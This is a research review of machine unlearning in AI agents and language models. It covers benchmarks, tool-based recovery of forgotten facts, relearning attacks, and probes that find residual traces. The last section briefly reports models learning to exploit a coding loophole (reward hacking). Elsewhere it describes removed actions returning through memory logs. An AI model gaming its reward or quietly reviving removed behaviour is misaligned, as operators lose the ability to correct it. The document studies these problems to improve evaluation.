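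*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how a withdrawn request affected an agent's choices. In 30 test sessions, a user told the agent to avoid a provider and later withdrew the request. The agent then had to choose between that provider and a nearly equivalent one. Each session ran twice, with the order of the two options reversed the second time.

| How the agent forgot | Avoided the provider | Mentioned the old preference |
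|---|---|---|
| Delete the memory record | 100% | 0% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 100% | 0% |
| Remove the original text but keep summaries | 80% | 0% |
| Restart without the preference | 32% | 0% |
| Selective replay | 32% | 0% |

Every method would have passed a test that searched the agent's answers for the old preference. The restart is the right baseline, because an agent that had never heard the preference still avoided the provider 32% of the time. Without that baseline, a tester might have assumed 50% was normal.

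Yao and colleagues' own method, selective replay, returns the agent to its state just before the preference appeared, then reruns the rest of the session with the preference removed. If the preference appeared at step 15 of a 20-step session, the agent has to redo only 6 steps. In their main tests, selective replay recomputed 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for a full restart. Deleting only the unwanted words from the cache was much less effective. The information still leaked in up to 93% of sessions because the cached results for later words already depended on the deleted ones. In the same way, the first episode in the five-cell column had already affected a neighboring cell.

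Replay gives the same result as a restart only if the later inputs would have been the same without the deleted information. That assumption is reasonable for a database lookup but not for a person, who might have replied differently to a different answer. A shop's log of customer visits has the same limitation.

Telling an agent to forget information also failed when testers asked more than one question. Across three sets of tasks, they recovered the information in every session by asking six differently worded questions. The prompt-based method that Ye and colleagues propose in *Secure Forgetting* may share this weakness.

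### Did AUBench's memory contain the forgotten facts?

Lin and colleagues designed their benchmark, AUBench, to test weights, memory and search together. It uses 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each. The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter language models on all the answers, then tried to remove the answers about ten authors with three unlearning methods. These were NPO and two versions of gradient ascent that also protect retained answers. They then tested each model alone, with a memory store, with a search tool that covered a fixed set of documents, and with both.

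The score measures word overlap with the correct answer. It is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers, so two ten-word answers with five words in common score 50%. The table averages the three unlearning methods, and each cell gives the score for the forgotten authors followed by the score for the other authors.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
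|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning, model alone | 49.8%, 50.2% | 43.6%, 43.4% |
| After unlearning, model alone | 39.5%, 44.5% | 19.9%, 25.3% |
| With memory | 40.9%, 62.6% | 26.5%, 51.0% |
| With search | 15.9%, 21.6% | 9.9%, 13.0% |
| With memory and search | 17.9%, 26.0% | 23.2%, 53.7% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that memory restores access to the forgotten facts. But according to the caption of their overview diagram, neither the memory store nor the search documents contained any record of the forgotten authors. If so, the agent could not have retrieved the facts from memory. Their description of the benchmark seems to contradict the caption, since it lists records for all 200 authors and all 4,000 facts.

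The scores fit the caption better. Memory raised the average score by 22 points for retained authors but by only 4 for forgotten ones. If the store had held facts about both groups, the two increases should have been more similar. The 4 points could come from notes about other authors, which might help the model phrase its answers like the reference answers. But in one example, a model with memory correctly gave the profession of a forgotten author's mother, which the model without memory had left out. Either the store contained the fact, or something in it helped the model recall or guess it.

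Search made the agents worse at everything, so the low scores in that row are not evidence of forgetting. With search alone, Qwen3-8B gave an empty answer to between 24% and 58% of questions. Nobody ran the original models with memory or search, which would have shown how much of the change was due to unlearning. AUBench therefore leaves its main question open. A clear test would run the same model with two memory stores that differ only in whether they contain the forgotten facts.

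Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, worry about what they call backflow, in which a model may recall a deleted fact from its weights, write it into a new memory note and read it again later. Their method deletes the memory first, so that the weight update doesn't draw on contaminated notes. It follows links from each deleted record to the summaries made from it, and keeps items that other records still support. It then trains the model to be as uncertain about the questions it should forget as a randomly initialized network.

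On one set of medical questions, accuracy from memory fell from 78% to 14% for deleted items and stayed at about 55% for the rest. The complete system scored 0.552 on a membership test, where 0.5 is chance. Editing only the weights gave 0.583, and cleaning only the memory gave 0.621. The two steps therefore seem to complement each other, but the experiments measure answers to questions, not an agent's actions.

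A removed action could return through the agent's memory. Suppose GiRPO has taught the household agent not to repeat the poisoned alarm-clock run, but the agent's memory still has a log of that run, marked as a success. When a similar task comes up, the software may put the log into the prompt, and the agent may follow it step by step. None of the experiments above combined an edited policy with a stored record of the old action sequence.

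### Tools that supply what the weights have lost

An agent with a search tool can look up information it was trained to forget. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used NPO to remove facts about public figures from a model with 4 billion parameters. Its score on those facts fell from 57.7 to 44.6, then rose to 68.6 with tools, which was higher than the original model's score without them. In a test on the contents of copyrighted books, the score fell from 37.9 to 9.7 and recovered to 29.8 with tools.

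An agent that had never known the facts could also have looked them up, so the recovery is compatible with the retraining criterion and doesn't mean that unlearning in the weights failed. The recovery still matters to an operator who wants the agent to withhold the information, a goal closer to non-reproduction.

For that purpose, Chen and colleagues add a stage of reinforcement learning that scores the whole trajectory. The agent gets 1 point for refusing or giving an uninformative answer, loses 0.5 for searching for the forbidden facts even if it finds nothing, and loses 2 for revealing them in the final answer. Other tasks reward correct answers and normal use of tools. Training with GRPO lowered the score on the forbidden facts from 68.6 to 47.5 and the score on related facts from 60.6 to 55.8. The agent still did slightly better on the forbidden facts than the model without tools, so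 the training removed most but not all of the advantage of searching.

Sometimes the forget target is a tool. Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, list reasons to unlearn one, such as security flaws, privacy rules and the tool no longer working. Disconnecting the tool may not be enough, because the ability to call it is in the model's weights and the agent might keep writing calls that fail or reach an insecure service. Cheng and Amiri's method, ToolDelete, aims to remove the skill of using the tool, which is broader than the individual examples that taught it. They also developed a membership test for tools. Tool unlearning is closer to unlearning a behavior than removing facts is, because success depends on which calls the agent makes.

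### How a relearning test works

An edited policy may have lost a behavior, or it may have kept most of what it needs and stopped acting on it. Retraining can help to tell these apart. Take a robot that used to grab the red cup when the instruction said blue:

1. Train several reference policies that never learned the habit.
2. Fine-tune the edited policy and the references on the same few demonstrations of the habit, with the same settings.
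3. After every ten updates, run each policy and record how often the habit appears.
4. Compare how many updates each policy needs before the habit appears in half of its runs.
5. Repeat the comparison with a new behavior that none of the policies has learned.

If the references need 200 updates and the edited policy needs 40, the edited policy has kept something that saves 160 updates. If both need about 200, there is little sign that it has kept anything. If the edited policy needs 400, the last step helps to explain why, because a policy that is also slow to learn the new behavior is probably damaged in general.

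The choice of training method can affect how quickly an agent appears to relearn a removed behavior. Reinforcement learning can reward a behavior only after the agent has tried it. If an edited agent shows the old behavior once in a thousand runs and trains on groups of eight runs, it will take about 125 groups on average to produce one example to reward. The agent would seem to relearn slowly even if it could still perform the behavior perfectly. Training on demonstrations avoids this problem, so a careful test would use both methods.

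*UNO* (2025) includes a version of this test for image generators. Each unlearned model and a retrained reference received 50 updates on 20 examples of the forgotten class. Every unlearned face model recovered the forgotten attribute more readily than the reference, which suggests that the models had kept some of it. With handwritten digits, the unlearned models recovered less than the reference. Each result comes from a single run with 128 generated images per measurement, so small differences mean little.

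### How easily language models relearn

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of relearning experiments on language models. In one experiment, the researchers used gradient ascent to carry out 100 requests to delete scientific abstracts and computer code from a model with 6 billion parameters, then briefly fine-tuned it on all the deleted text. Each table cell gives accuracy on the forget set, followed by accuracy on retained text.

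| Learning rate for unlearning | Original | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9%, 65.5% | 16.8%, 14.4% | 80.8%, 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 78.9%, 65.5% | 9.1%, 6.2% | 80.0%, 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 78.9%, 65.5% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 2.1%, 1.8% |

All three models seemed badly damaged after unlearning, but two recovered completely. The third never recovered and had also lost its other abilities. Xu and colleagues classify such outcomes by whether the forgetting is reversible and whether it damages other abilities. An operator wants irreversible forgetting that leaves other abilities intact, which their main experiments never produced. Even 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

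The method that came closest to lasting removal edits only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after fine-tuning on unrelated data. However, accuracy on retained text also fell by 14 points. Someone who still had the deleted text could presumably have restored more of the accuracy on the forget set.

These experiments lack a reference model that never saw the deleted text. Fine-tuning on an abstract would also teach it to such a model, so some of the recovery may be ordinary learning. Ordinary learning is unlikely to explain all of it, given how quickly and completely the text recovered and that retained text recovered too. Comparison with a reference model would show how much of the recovery came from traces in the weights.

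A failure to relearn can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. Two versions that had selectively forgotten this knowledge regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Some others regained little only because their general abilities had collapsed.

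The starting point also affects the result. Suppose one model goes from 30% to 60% accuracy after relearning and another goes from 50% to 65%. The first gained twice as much, but the second ended with higher accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) addresses this by saving the model after each pass through the data and comparing versions that had unlearned to the same degree. For policies, this would mean comparing edits that had reduced the behavior to the same rate.

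### Looking for traces inside the network

A tester with access to the weights can also look directly for traces of the removed behavior. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a probe to distinguish a model's internal activity on memorized passages from its activity on similar passages it had not memorized, then tested the probe on passages not used to train it. In a small model that had memorized one sentence, five published unlearning methods changed what the model wrote but left the probe's accuracy at 100%.

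They also found that some training reversed the pattern the probe had learned, so its accuracy fell below 50%. A probe that gets almost every answer wrong still separates the two groups, and swapping its labels would make it accurate, but a careless auditor might record the low score as complete removal. The audit also needs controls, because a network with random weights gave a weaker version of the same signal.

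In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show why relearning can be so quick. They trained a tiny network to stop reporting one feature of its input while keeping the layer that encoded the input fixed. Restoring only the output's bias, a single number, raised the network's ability to detect the feature from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is chance. When the encoding layer could change at the same rate as the rest of the network during unlearning, restoring the bias no longer helped. An edit confined to the last layers of a policy may be similarly easy to undo, though nobody has established this for agents.

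### The missing test on policies

The language-model results concern facts and text and may not apply to actions. A model must have a fact in its weights or get it from somewhere else, while an agent can often rediscover a behavior from the reward. In Wong and colleagues' coding exercise, for example, models that had never exploited the loophole learned to do so in all ten runs. If an operator removes that hack but leaves the loophole open, training will probably bring it back even if the removal was perfect. Its return would suggest that a trace remained only if the model relearned the hack faster than a new model learns it.

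No published experiment seems to make this comparison for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The closest test on robot policies is by Ding and colleagues, who simulated an owner giving consent again after MUTE had removed a behavior. The behavior returned within four rounds. They don't report how many rounds the oracle would have needed to learn it for the first time, so it's unclear whether the robot still remembered the behavior or just learned it quickly.
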